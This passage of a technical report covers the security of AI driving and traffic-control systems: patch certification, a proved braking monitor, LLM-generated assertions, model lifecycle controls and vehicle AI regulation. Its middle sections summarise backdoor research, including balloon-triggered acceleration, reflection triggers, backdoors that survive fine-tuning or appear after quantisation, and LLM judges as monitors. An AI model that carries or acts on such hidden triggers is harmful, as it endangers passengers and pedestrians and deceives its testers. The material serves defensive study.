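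PatchCleanser, a widely used method, is a more elaborate version of the covering defence described earlier. If all the masked copies of an image receive the same label, the software accepts that label. If they disagree, it adds a second mask to check whether a patch is responsible. PatchCleanser can certify a test image if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applies this method to German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. Training the classifiers on masked images made a large difference.

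| Classifier | Certified, normal training | Certified, masked training | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide convolutional network | 1.7% | 53.5% | 0.6 points |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 60.0% | 2.4 points |

The defence reduces accuracy only slightly, but 40% or more of the signs still have no guarantee. Against actual digital patches, it raised accuracy from 72.8% to 80.9% for the first network and from 74.6% to 85.7% for the second. These patches targeted the undefended classifier, so an attacker who adapts to the defence might do better on the signs without a guarantee. The tests did not include printed patches.

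Results on ordinary photographs vary as much. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy from 45.5% to 73.6% for patches covering 2% of the image, depending on the defence and the classifier.

Checking also takes time. The traffic-sign study needed 666 classifier runs per image, which matches 36 masks used singly and in every pair. A small classifier can do this quickly in a laboratory. In operation, the software can often stop after the single masks, but those 36 runs would still take a model as fast as Alpamayo-R1 about a second.

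The permitted patch sizes are realistic for some roadside attacks. The bus-shelter patch that Fernandez and colleagues tested filled 5% to 7% of the picture's width at 10 metres, which is less than 1% of its area if the patch appears square. However, the certificates above apply to classifiers that choose a label from a fixed list. They do not cover a VLM that writes a description and recommends an action, or attacks that use a larger sign or several patches.

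### Proving the monitor instead

A monitor can be small enough to analyse completely. A junction with eight traffic movements has 2⁸ = 256 combinations of green lights, so engineers can check the conflict monitor's table against every one. A monitor in a car deals with continuous speeds and distances, but a short proof can cover them all.

Take a simple rule for the example car, with *d* the distance to an occupied crossing and *v* the speed. The monitor runs every *T* = 0.1 seconds. The model can accelerate the car by at most *a*, and the brakes can slow it by at least *b*. The monitor accepts the model's command only if

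*d* − (*v*T + *a*T²/2) ≥ (*v* + *a*T)²/(2*b*)

The left side is the distance that remains after one cycle of full acceleration. The right side is the braking distance at the new speed. If the condition fails, the monitor brakes at *b*.

The proof shows that if the car can stop before the crossing at the start of a cycle, it can still do so at the end:

1. If the monitor accepts the command, the condition guarantees enough room even after full acceleration.
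2. If the monitor brakes, the remaining distance and the required braking distance shrink by the same amount, so the car can still stop.

The same argument applies to each cycle, so the proof covers the whole approach. Its only assumption about the model's command is that it stays within the limit *a*, so it holds for every sign, patch and backdoor that can affect only that command. At 50 km/h, with *a* = 3 m/s² and *b* = 4 m/s², the monitor starts braking when less than 26.6 metres remain.

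The remaining risk is that the assumptions are false. A distance sensor must detect the pedestrian while the car can still stop, and it must not overestimate the distance. The monitor must run in every cycle, and the brakes must respond without delay. If a wet road allows braking at only 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 4, a car that begins braking at the last permitted moment reaches the crossing at 25 km/h, half its original speed. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the first assumption fails because the car is already too close to stop.

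Engineers can test these assumptions much more easily than they can test every possible image. They can measure braking on wet and worn surfaces, build in a margin for delays, and attack the pedestrian sensor separately. They also have to verify the program that implements the rule, because a proof that assumes metres per second does not apply if the code receives kilometres per hour.

### Assertions written by language models

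The chips that run a monitor or a signal controller need verification as well. Engineers write precise rules about a chip's signals, called assertions, often in the SystemVerilog language. An assertion for a signal controller might require that the north–south and east–west greens never be on together. A formal tool then looks for a sequence of inputs that breaks the rule.

Writing security assertions requires a detailed understanding of the design and its possible weaknesses. *(Security) Assertions by Large Language Models* (2023) describes the work as slow and error-prone, and investigates whether LLMs could do it. *LAAG-RV* (2024) reports that an early study with OpenAI's Codex generated more than 75,600 assertions under different conditions, but only about 4.53% were correct. More detailed comments and context improved the results.

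*LLM-Guided Security Claim Generation for Autonomous Vehicle in Smart Urban Systems* (2025) also uses Codex, on four kinds of hardware: traffic signal controllers, encryption modules, registers that control privileges, and the reset logic of analogue-to-digital converters. More than 50% of the assertions were correct when Codex had the complete design context, but performance dropped significantly with minimal input. The researchers corrected syntax errors and used simulation to check the results.

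A success rate slightly above half can save engineers time on first drafts, but it is far too low for unreviewed use. If a team has 20 security requirements and half the assertions are wrong, about ten requirements may have no valid check. Newer models may do better, depending on what researchers count as success. In *CHARGE* (2026), engineers could load 89% of the generated assertions into a formal tool without syntax errors or invalid signals, but an assertion that loads correctly can still express the wrong rule.

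An assertion can be true simply because its condition never occurs. For example, "if the reset and the emergency signal are both on, all lights are red" is always true if the two signals can never be on together, regardless of how the lights behave. Engineers call this a vacuous assertion, and *LASA* (2025) describes it as a common problem with LLM-based methods.

Different checks have to catch these errors:

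- A compiler rejects invalid syntax and signals that do not exist.
- A formal tool checks whether the condition after "if" can ever occur.
- Engineers plant known faults in copies of the design and confirm that the assertions detect them.
- A person who understands the threat analysis compares each assertion with the security requirement it should express.

The last check needs a source other than the chip design. *CHARGE* points out that a possibly buggy design cannot serve as its own specification, and that security verification usually has no separate specification for a particular design. An LLM that reads only the design of a faulty signal controller might write an assertion that permits the fault, and the formal tool would then correctly prove that the controller satisfies it.

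The threat analysis can be a separate source of properties to verify. *An approach to formal verification of autonomous vehicle systems* (2026) uses language processing to extract security details from threat-analysis texts and turn them into properties, with a high-level 5G V2X design as its example. An engineer still has to review the extraction, because the formal tool can't check for a threat that the properties omit.

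## Managing risk from training data to retirement

A test result or proof applies only to the model weights, prompts and settings that were examined. A car may stay on the road for more than a decade, and its manufacturer may replace the language model many times in that time. The manufacturer also buys much of the model ready-made, so some of the risk arises before its own engineers start work.

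Researchers have paid little attention to managing risk from training data to retirement. Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026), in *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, reviewed 35 studies and found only one with a partial risk management system and one with a partial vulnerability assessment.

The table shows one way to divide the work. Job titles vary, but each stage needs a named person who can stop it without permission from whoever is responsible for the launch date. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if the file is altered.

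| Stage | Main risk | Control | Record | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of base model | The supplied model has a backdoor | Origin checks and attack tests before purchase | Supplier, version, fingerprint | Supplier security lead |
| Data collection | Someone plants harmful examples | Limit on each source's share; manual samples | Source and date of each batch | Data lead |
| Fine-tuning | Training adds a backdoor or weakens a defence | Restricted access; repeated attack tests | Code, data version, settings | Training lead |
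| Compression | The smaller model behaves differently | Tests on the compressed file | Tool, settings, both fingerprints | Test lead |
| Release | Managers overlook a failed test | Written release rule | Signed decision with reasons | Product safety officer |
| Over-the-air update | A bad version reaches every car | Staged rollout and rollback | Version in each car | Update manager |
| Monitoring | Nobody notices an attack | Alerts by place, version and car | Event logs | Duty engineer |
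| Incident response | The response is late or causes new harm | Rehearsed ways to switch functions off | Timeline of decisions | Incident lead |
| Retirement | Cars keep running an unsupported model | End date and a mode without the model | Archived model, proof of data deletion | Product safety officer |

### Backdoors in driving models

The main threat during training is a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears. The attacker may be the model's supplier, someone who contributes training images, or a contractor who fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a specific task). *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes deliberate backdoors in driving models as largely unexplored, so the evidence comes from a few studies.

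Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) assume in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* that the attacker supplies the vision-language model. They tested two general-purpose models, using everyday objects as triggers. The backdoored LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92 of 100 photographs in which people held a red balloon. It scored 79.6% on a standard test of answering questions about images, compared with 79.8% for the clean model, so a buyer who checked only that score would not notice the backdoor.

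Testers might have found the backdoor by reading the most dangerous answers, because LLaVA-1.5 also recommended sudden acceleration for 1.1% of ordinary street images. This check would not work for every model, since the rate for the other one, MiniGPT-4, was 0.0% with the same trigger. Ni and colleagues did not connect either model to a car, where a planner or monitor might have blocked the acceleration.

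A backdoor can also do harm without changing the answer. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model add irrelevant text before its answer, which is usually still correct. The trigger is a faint reflection in the camera image. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded in 0% to 46% of cases, depending on the model, the reflected object and the added text.

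In one example, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. Liu and colleagues measured answer length rather than response time, but if Alpamayo-R1's reasoning grew by the same 30%, its total time would rise from 99 to about 120 milliseconds. A test that grades only content would not detect this, so acceptance tests should also measure length and response time. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring output length and switching to a fallback when it is unusual, though they did not test any defence.

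For one trigger, the attack's success rate rose from about 3% when 5% of the images were poisoned to 71% when 20% were. The paper gives identical figures for two kinds of added text at three of the four poisoning levels, possibly because of a copying error, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values. The trend supports limiting how much training data comes from any one source, although other backdoors may need fewer poisoned examples.

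### When clean training is not enough

Further training on clean data can remove a backdoor. In one test by Ni and colleagues, training on 3,000 clean images cut the attack success rate to as low as zero. They call this infeasible for companies that rely on outside models, because it takes almost as much effort as fine-tuning a clean model. But a carmaker probably has to adapt a purchased model to its own cameras anyway, so the extra effort may be small.

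Some backdoors survive fine-tuning. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in vision-language-action models for robots and then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as a customer would. The attack still succeeded in 91.0% of cases in simulation and 79.8% on a real robot arm, compared with 38.8% and 36.6% for an earlier type of backdoor.

Fine-tuning changed the vision and language parts of the model 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts closest to the robot's actions, so a customer's training may leave much of the supplier's model almost unchanged. However, the study's success rate mainly measures how often the trigger made the robot fail its task, which does not necessarily mean the robot moved dangerously. Nobody has shown that such a trigger survives fine-tuning in a production car.

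Checking the base model is not enough either. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025), a Binghamton University study accepted for a 2026 robotics conference, examined household robots that send requests to an LLM on a central server. Each robot adds a small set of parameters that adapt the LLM to its task. The researchers put the backdoor in these parameters and left the LLM unchanged, so inspecting the LLM would reveal nothing wrong.

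The attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases across seven models when the command contained a trigger word. Without one, the backdoored planners scored at least 99.4% on the study's measure of safe behaviour. They also completed slightly more simulated household tasks on average than the clean planners. An attacker still has to get the trigger word into the command, which in a car might mean altering navigation text or speaking to the cabin assistant.

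### A second model as judge

In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), from the same university group, propose a defence that uses another LLM to judge a robot's plan before and during execution. They tested six judges on household plans, and in some of these they had spread harmful actions among ordinary ones.

When the judges read each plan in a single pass, the best caught 96% of the harmful plans and the worst 51%. At least 90% of the plans each judge flagged were harmful. Checking one action at a time, with an updated description of the room, helped the weaker judges. Three stronger judges caught about as many harmful plans as before but raised more false alarms. For Grok-3-mini, the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 93% to 69%.

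Altaweel and colleagues assume that the judge is trustworthy. If a carmaker fine-tunes the planner and the judge from the same base model, one backdoor could affect both. The harmful plans also came from a specially built dataset, so the results do not show how well a judge would catch plans from a planner with a real backdoor.

This kind of judge would suit a control centre better than a car, because it is probably too slow to check a driving path ten times a second. The braking rule proved in the previous section gives the car stronger protection.

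### Compression can change behaviour

Large models often need compression to fit a vehicle's computer. A common method, quantisation, stores each weight *w* with fewer bits by rounding it to a multiple of a step size *s*:

*ŵ* = *s* × round(*w*/*s*)

With a rounding step of *s* = 0.1, the weights 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different full-size models have the same compressed version. A model can behave well at full size even though its compressed version is identical to that of a harmful model.

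*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) shows, using military translation, that compressing a language model can activate a hidden backdoor. The backdoored models never confused friend and foe in the test before compression, but reversed the two in up to 85% of cases afterwards. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a similar effect in an image classifier, where attack success rose from 14.8% at full precision to above 90% with 8-bit weights.

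Neither study tested a driving model, and Dardini and colleagues used synthetic messages that may have made the attack easier. Still, the mechanism does not depend on the subject matter. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) notes that most evaluations of backdoor defences use full-precision models, so their results may not apply to the quantized version in the car.

The team should repeat its attack tests on the production computer, using the exact model file that the car will run. Changing the compression method is a poor substitute, because the attacks survived some changes but not others. The team should treat any such change as a new model version.

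### What a signature cannot reveal

Model provenance is the record of where a model came from, including who trained it, on what data and from which earlier model. A supplier can support this record by signing the fingerprint of the weight file. The car checks the signature before installation and whenever the model starts, and rejects the file if it has changed.

As with V2X messages, a valid signature shows that the key holder approved the file, but not that its content is harmless. In the attack by Ni and colleagues, the dishonest supplier could give the backdoored model a valid signature. A signature does not show whether someone poisoned the data or stole the key.

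Compressing a model creates a new file with a new fingerprint, so the supplier's signature no longer covers it. The carmaker has to sign the new file and record which original it came from. Without that record, a technician might find two valid signatures but not know whether anyone had checked that one file came from the other.

A component inventory lists everything that can change the system's behaviour. For the example car, it should include:

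- the base model, with its version and fingerprint;
- any added parameters, such as those that carried the backdoor in the robot study;
- the training datasets, system prompt and compression settings;
- the software that runs the model;
- the monitor and its thresholds.

The inventory is most useful when someone finds a flaw. Suppose a researcher discovers a backdoor in a base model that a carmaker uses in its driving adviser, its cabin assistant and a tool for workshop staff. A complete inventory lets the security team find all three in minutes and switch off the adviser first. Otherwise, the team may repair the adviser but forget the workshop tool, which could still give mechanics dangerous instructions.

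### On board or in the cloud

The choice of where to run the model determines who controls changes and what happens when the connection fails.

| Issue | Model in the car | Model in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Update control | The carmaker chooses when each car changes | The supplier may change the model for all cars at once |
| Connection loss | The model keeps working | The car gets no answers |
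| Unannounced changes | The car can check the file's fingerprint | The car receives only answers |
| Urgent repair | May take weeks to reach every car | May take minutes |

Cloud hosting is a poor choice for immediate driving decisions because a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres during a two-second loss of connection. A cabin assistant can report the lost connection and wait for it to return. A car that uses cloud advice for less urgent tasks, such as choosing a route, should be able to finish the trip without that advice.

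A supplier can change a cloud model without telling its customers. The contract should fix the model version and require notice of changes, and the carmaker can check for unannounced changes by asking the same 200 test questions every day. If a change affects 1% of answers at random, this test has an 87% chance of including at least one affected answer (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). The model's settings must keep its normal answers stable, or random variation will hide the change. The test would still miss a new backdoor unless one of the questions contained its trigger.

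Keeping the model on board makes changes easier to control, but several carmakers may still build on the same base model, so an attacker who studies one product may learn how to attack the others. Sharing a model also helps security, because more people examine it and one discovery can lead to repairs in many products. Carmakers should agree in advance how a supplier will warn all of them at once.

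Distillation complicates the inventory further because a small in-car model may contain none of its teacher's files. It may still learn a backdoor from the teacher, though this may depend on whether the trigger appears in the training images. The record should name the teacher so that engineers know which models to retest.

### An update that improves the average

Suppose the Level 4 car runs version 5 of its VLM adviser, and developers finish version 6. The team tests both on 9,700 ordinary scenes and repeats the 300 attack trials from the original release.

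| Result | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice in ordinary scenes | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Attacks that turn "yield" into "proceed" | 0 of 300 | 9 of 300 |
| Correct advice over all 10,000 scenes | 97.1% | 98.0% |

Version 6 has a better overall score than version 5 but fails a test that version 5 passed. If both versions were equally vulnerable, the chance of all nine failures occurring in version 6 would be only about 1 in 500. The monitor stops the car in all nine cases, but the safety argument relied on two layers of protection, and one is now weaker.

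The team should agree on a release rule before it sees such results:

1. A new version must pass every attack test that an earlier version passed.
2. No safety measure may get worse by more than a margin set in advance.
3. Better average driving cannot compensate for a failure of the first two conditions.
4. Only the product safety officer can grant an exception, which must limit the affected function and expire on a fixed date.

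This rule blocks the release of version 6. A strict rule can harm people by delaying an improvement, while protecting them from an attack that may never happen. If 100,000 cars each drive 40 kilometres a day, and version 6 would prevent one injury every 10 million kilometres, a two-week delay means five or six additional injuries.

Using the exception, the manufacturer could release version 6 but make the planner ignore "proceed" at crossings, where the attack works. Drivers would benefit from the improvement away from crossings, but cars might wait a little longer at them. This configuration is new, so it needs its own tests before release.

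Meanwhile, the developers look for the cause. They may find that new training images of handwritten roadworks signs taught the model to give text too much weight. They add examples in which the model should ignore a sign, and call the retrained model version 7. Passing the nine trials that failed earlier would prove little if the developers trained on those same signs. The team has to repeat the full test and let the attackers prepare new signs for version 7.

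### Staged rollout and rollback

Version 7 passes, and the update manager sends it to a few cars first. In the table, we assume that each stage lasts a week and that version 7 has a hidden fault that appears once per million kilometres.

| Cars | Distance in a week | Chance of not seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28,000 km | 97% |
| 1,000 | 280,000 km | 76% |
| 10,000 | 2.8 million km | 6% |

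Small rollout stages help find common problems, such as an update that fails to install or a sharp rise in needless braking. But they provide only weak evidence about rare faults and little protection against a patient attacker, who can wait until every car has the new version. The rollout should stop automatically if monitor interventions or response times exceed preset limits, so that nobody has to argue for a pause.

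To allow rollback, the car keeps the previous model version in separate storage and switches back to it while parked. It should also restore that version's monitor settings and prompts, because an older model may not work safely with thresholds chosen for a newer one.

Rollback can also help an attacker. An old version still has a valid signature, so someone who can send updates might reinstall one with a known weakness. The car should keep a protected list of permitted versions and reject all others. If the previous version is no longer safe, the car needs a simpler mode without the VLM.

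### Telling an attack from an ordinary error

After release, the most useful warning is often a pattern across several cars. Engineers can find these patterns by comparing interventions by the monitor, response times and conflicting sensor readings across places, software versions and vehicles.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Many cars at one place | A roadside object, possibly a malicious sign | Replay the images with the object covered |
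| One version in many places | A faulty update or a backdoor | Replay the same scenes on the previous version |
| One car in many places | A damaged sensor or tampering | Inspect the car |
| Many versions at the same time | A shared service or false messages | Check server and message records |

Because video alone is not enough for replay, the log should hold the time and position, the fingerprints of the model and any added parameters, several seconds of sensor data, and all text that reached the model. It should also hold the model's output and response time, the monitor's decision, and the car's actual motion. For V2X messages, it should include the result of the signature check.

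If the model's advice changes from "proceed" to "yield" when engineers cover a sign in the recording, the sign probably caused the error. The error may still be accidental, for example if a shop owner put up an advertisement that happened to confuse the model. Identical signs at five crossings would suggest an attack. Police or road staff may have to visit the site, because a camera recording rarely shows who put up a sign.

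An intruder may try to erase evidence of the intrusion, so the car should store its log where the model's software cannot delete entries. Each entry should include the fingerprint of the previous one so that missing records are easy to detect.

### Privacy limits on the logs

The same recordings can show faces, number plates and where someone lives. Sending them all would also use a lot of data. Six cameras that each record ten 200-kilobyte images a second produce 360 megabytes in 30 seconds. If every car in a fleet of 100,000 sent one such recording a day, the total would be 36 terabytes a day.

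A sensible design continuously overwrites old recordings in the car and saves a short segment only after a defined event. The car first sends a small record without images. If the pattern suggests an attack, an investigator can request the recording. The log should exclude cabin conversations unless the assistant's input is part of the incident, and even then the relevant command may be enough.

Blurring faces and plates before upload protects bystanders, but it can destroy evidence if the pattern is on someone's clothing. The manufacturer can keep an encrypted original for a limited time and require two people to approve access. For instance, it could delete unused recordings after 30 days and keep those for an open investigation longer. The law may require different periods.

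### Incident response and retirement

Suppose 40 cars report the same conflict at a crossing within an hour, when the usual number is one a day. The duty engineer should be able to disable the VLM's advice at that crossing immediately, at any hour. Turning it back on can require several people, because a mistaken shutdown usually does less harm than a mistaken restart.

A remote command to stop the whole fleet would be dangerous. If 5% of 100,000 cars are driving, it would stop 5,000 of them, some in tunnels. The command should instead switch cars to a tested mode without the vision-language model, or let them finish the current trip at reduced speed. An attacker who steals the credentials to send it could still disrupt service, but could not use it to stop every car at once.

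The incident lead then asks the road authority to remove the sign, preserves the logs and warns other companies that use the same base model. The team adds the sign to its permanent attack tests to detect the weakness if it returns in a future version. A repaired model follows the normal release rule and staged rollout, with shorter stages if the danger is urgent. Staff should rehearse the whole response at least once before the first public release.

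Carmakers should also plan for the model's retirement before they sell the first car. A model supplier may end support after three years, while the car remains in use for another twelve. The contract should give the carmaker the files and rights it needs to repair the model without the supplier. Once nobody can repair the model, the car should switch permanently to a mode that works without it, even if this removes a feature the owner paid for.

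When a car reaches the scrapyard, the dismantler should erase personal data and security keys from the car's computer. The manufacturer archives a copy of the model and its inventory because investigators may have to reconstruct an accident years later.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use. For the example car, the top claim could be that version 7 is acceptably safe and secure for driverless trips in one named city at up to 50 km/h. The claim includes these limits because tests in that city do not support a claim about motorways.

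| Supporting claim | Evidence | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad VLM advice cannot make the car enter an occupied crossing | Proof of the braking rule; tests with the output fixed at "proceed" | New brakes, sensors or monitor; any entry into an occupied crossing |
| Changing the VLM's advice takes substantial effort | 300 trials with new signs; hours and queries spent by testers | Retraining; a new published attack; a working sign on the road |
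| The car runs the model that the team tested, and its origin is known | Signatures, inventory, tests on the compressed file | A stolen key; a backdoor found in the base model |
| Staff can detect an attack and limit it across the fleet | Rehearsals, alert times, rollback tests | A missed attack; a failed rehearsal; the end of support |

The evidence for each claim should include the fingerprints of the files it applies to. If someone changes the monitor's threshold, software can then mark the affected tests as out of date. The product safety officer decides whether the cars may continue driving while the team repeats those tests.

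An assurance case can look complete but miss something important, particularly when its writers want the product to ship, so a reviewer from outside the project should look for gaps. For example, the four claims in the table do not cover needless stops. The reviewer should reject the top claim until the team adds evidence that a sign cannot cause dangerous braking. The reviewer should also ask whether two claims depend on the same pedestrian sensor.

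The assurance case can fail without any change to the car. If researchers report a backdoor in the base model, the files still match their signatures and the old test results are still accurate, but the claim about the model's origin no longer gives the same assurance. The manufacturer then has to restrict the VLM or show that the remaining protections are sufficient.

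## What laws and standards require, and how far research meets them

A manufacturer writes its own assurance case, but in the European Union and many other countries it cannot sell a car until a public authority has approved the vehicle type. To grant this type approval, the authority examines a representative vehicle and the manufacturer's tests and procedures. Traffic control software falls under different laws. The legal requirements for a language model therefore depend on whether it drives a car or sets traffic signals, and for cars they also differ between Levels 2 and 3.

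### Security and updates in approved vehicles

UN Regulation No. 155 requires a carmaker to run a cybersecurity management system, a set of documented procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring the risk of attack. The authority assesses these procedures and issues a certificate for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the carmaker must then present a risk assessment, the protections it chose and tests of how well they work. Most carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434 for this, although the regulation does not prescribe it. After the sale, the carmaker must watch for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. In the EU, these rules have covered all new cars since July 2024.

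UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer has to record which software versions affect approved functions, check whether an update changes anything the authority approved, and protect updates against tampering. If an update fails, the car must return to the previous version or a safe state.

Retraining a driving model counts as such a change. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a UN document on AI in vehicle safety systems. According to the document, regulated systems do not learn while customers drive them, and retraining produces a new version that needs fresh validation, a new assessment and a controlled update under Regulation 156. A carmaker could not treat version 6 of the example car's adviser as a minor correction just because it does the same job as version 5.

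Regulation 155 still applies after production of a vehicle type ends. In May 2026, Germany asked the UN working group what should happen if the manufacturer goes out of business (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The question is pressing for cars with language models because a bankrupt company cannot retrain a model after someone publishes a new attack. The mode that works without the model should therefore not depend on the manufacturer's servers.

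Another gap is that a manufacturer can have its procedures assessed in one country and its cars in another, possibly without anyone comparing the two. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) describes a proposal to prevent this by refusing type approval unless the same authority also issued the certificates for the manufacturer's security and update procedures.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

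On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists the two texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can turn into national law.

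As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that it would take effect about a month after the vote, but the notice is the better guide because it has legal effect. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the suppliers' association CLEPA, roughly agrees with the notice, predicting implementation around late 2026 or early 2027.

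The regulation covers Level 3 automation and above. Manufacturers must show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human, using a safety case backed by simulation, track tests and road tests. According to UN News, they also need an audited safety management system, continuous monitoring after sale and a recorder for safety-relevant data. The EU already has similar type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to the recitals, manufacturers must report specified data from cars in use.

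Level 2 systems, including those that Mercedes-Benz and XPENG offer today, fall outside Regulation 185. UN Regulation No. 171 covers these driver assistance systems. It requires manufacturers to demonstrate their safety management every three years and to report yearly on how the systems perform, but only until production ends, when many of the cars will still be on the road.

Regulation 185 covers cybersecurity, but the details are unsettled. In September 2026, the UN task force on cybersecurity and software updates still had a review of these requirements on its agenda, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Draft guidance on incident reporting, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would require manufacturers to report "any cybersecurity threat" to a safety-relevant electronic control unit. An earlier wording covered only units that an attacker had compromised.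 The new wording is broader but still centres on the car's electronics. If an attacker uses a roadside sign to mislead a vision-language model, every control unit works normally. The manufacturer could therefore classify the event as a driving error, and the authority might never learn that it was an attack.

The regulation also does not cover some harms that a language model could cause. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a security vendor's summary, notes that choosing a destination and planning a route are not part of the driving task. A car could therefore meet all the driving requirements and still take a passenger to the wrong town because someone had manipulated its assistant.

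### Why most of the AI Act does not bind carmakers directly

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product, such as a lift or a car (Article 6(1)), or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in the management of road traffic (Article 6(2)).

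Only a few provisions of the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems in cars. Article 2(2) sets this limit for products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's type-approval laws for motor vehicles. Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15, which cover risk management, logging, human oversight and robustness, do not apply to these systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 2(2) in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's text.

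A carmaker therefore has no direct duty under those four articles for its driving model. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules on AI safety components. Until it writes those rules, the UN regulations and existing EU vehicle law remain the main source of security duties.

Article 2(2) removes most of the high-risk duties for vehicles, but industry summaries can be misleading on this point. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from a partnership of transport companies and public bodies, says the duties take effect on 2 August 2028 for products such as "vehicle safety components". That date is correct for products in Annex I, but most of the duties do not apply to vehicles.

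A few parts of the Act may still affect a car, including the new Article 60a, which does apply. According to a European Parliament summary, the Omnibus is meant to make real-world testing possible for Section B systems. Article 2(2) limits the Act only for high-risk systems, so a cabin assistant with no safety role remains subject to the ordinary transparency rules. Since August 2026, it has had to tell users that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. The Act's duties therefore apply more directly to the cabin assistant than to the model that steers the car.

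### Traffic control as a high-risk use

The exception for vehicles does not cover control centres. An LLM that serves as a safety component in road traffic management has to meet the high-risk duties from 2 December 2027. The European Union postponed this date from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Article | Duty | What it could mean for an LLM that proposes signal plans |
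|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks over the system's whole life, including foreseeable misuse | Treat false incident reports as a foreseeable risk and set test limits in advance |
| 12 | Record events automatically | Save the report, the proposed plan, the results of all checks and the operator's decision |
| 14 | Let people understand, override and stop the system, and counter over-reliance | Show detector data before the model's explanation, and allow a shutdown at one junction |
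| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test with manipulated reports and poisoned training data |

These duties apply only if the model is a safety component, a term the Omnibus narrowed. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its purpose, but other systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or user assistance are not.

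An LLM that summarises yesterday's traffic for a weekly meeting is clearly outside the definition. A model that sets green times is harder to classify. Its plans can pass every signal check and still do harm, as in the earlier capacity example, and shortening a pedestrian phase can endanger people more directly. Its supplier might still call it an optimisation tool and argue that the conflict monitor prevents dangerous signals. A traffic authority should probably treat any LLM with this much influence as high-risk until official guidance or a court settles the question.

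The classification could give suppliers a reason to engineer their systems well, because a supplier can better argue that a failure of the model endangers nobody if an independent program enforces minimum green times, capacity limits and ambulance access. The supplier should have to prove this by testing the whole system with the model's output fixed at its worst permitted value.

The postponement also comes with a grace period. If a supplier lawfully sells the first unit of a signal controller in November 2027, it can keep selling that controller after 2 December without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the LLM counts as a significant change. If it does, suppliers have an incentive to leave weaknesses unrepaired, because fixing one by retraining would require them to bring the whole product into compliance. The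 Commission could remove this incentive by stating how it will treat security repairs.

The Omnibus also affects relationships with model suppliers. A company that sells a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model for it, setting out the information and technical access the company needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if anyone can download the model. Such an agreement should help a signal company investigate a suspected backdoor, but it is hard to see how the company would negotiate one for a model it downloaded from a public website.

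The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions under that law automatically counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A declaration that covers only passwords, encryption and updates should therefore not be enough for an LLM that reads public reports.

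### The United States and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of seeking approval as they do in the EU, and the regulator can order a recall if it finds a defect. In May 2026, Inside Global Tech reported that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. The Department of Transportation had published the draft Global Technical Regulation for comment in January, but it would bind US manufacturers only after national rulemaking.

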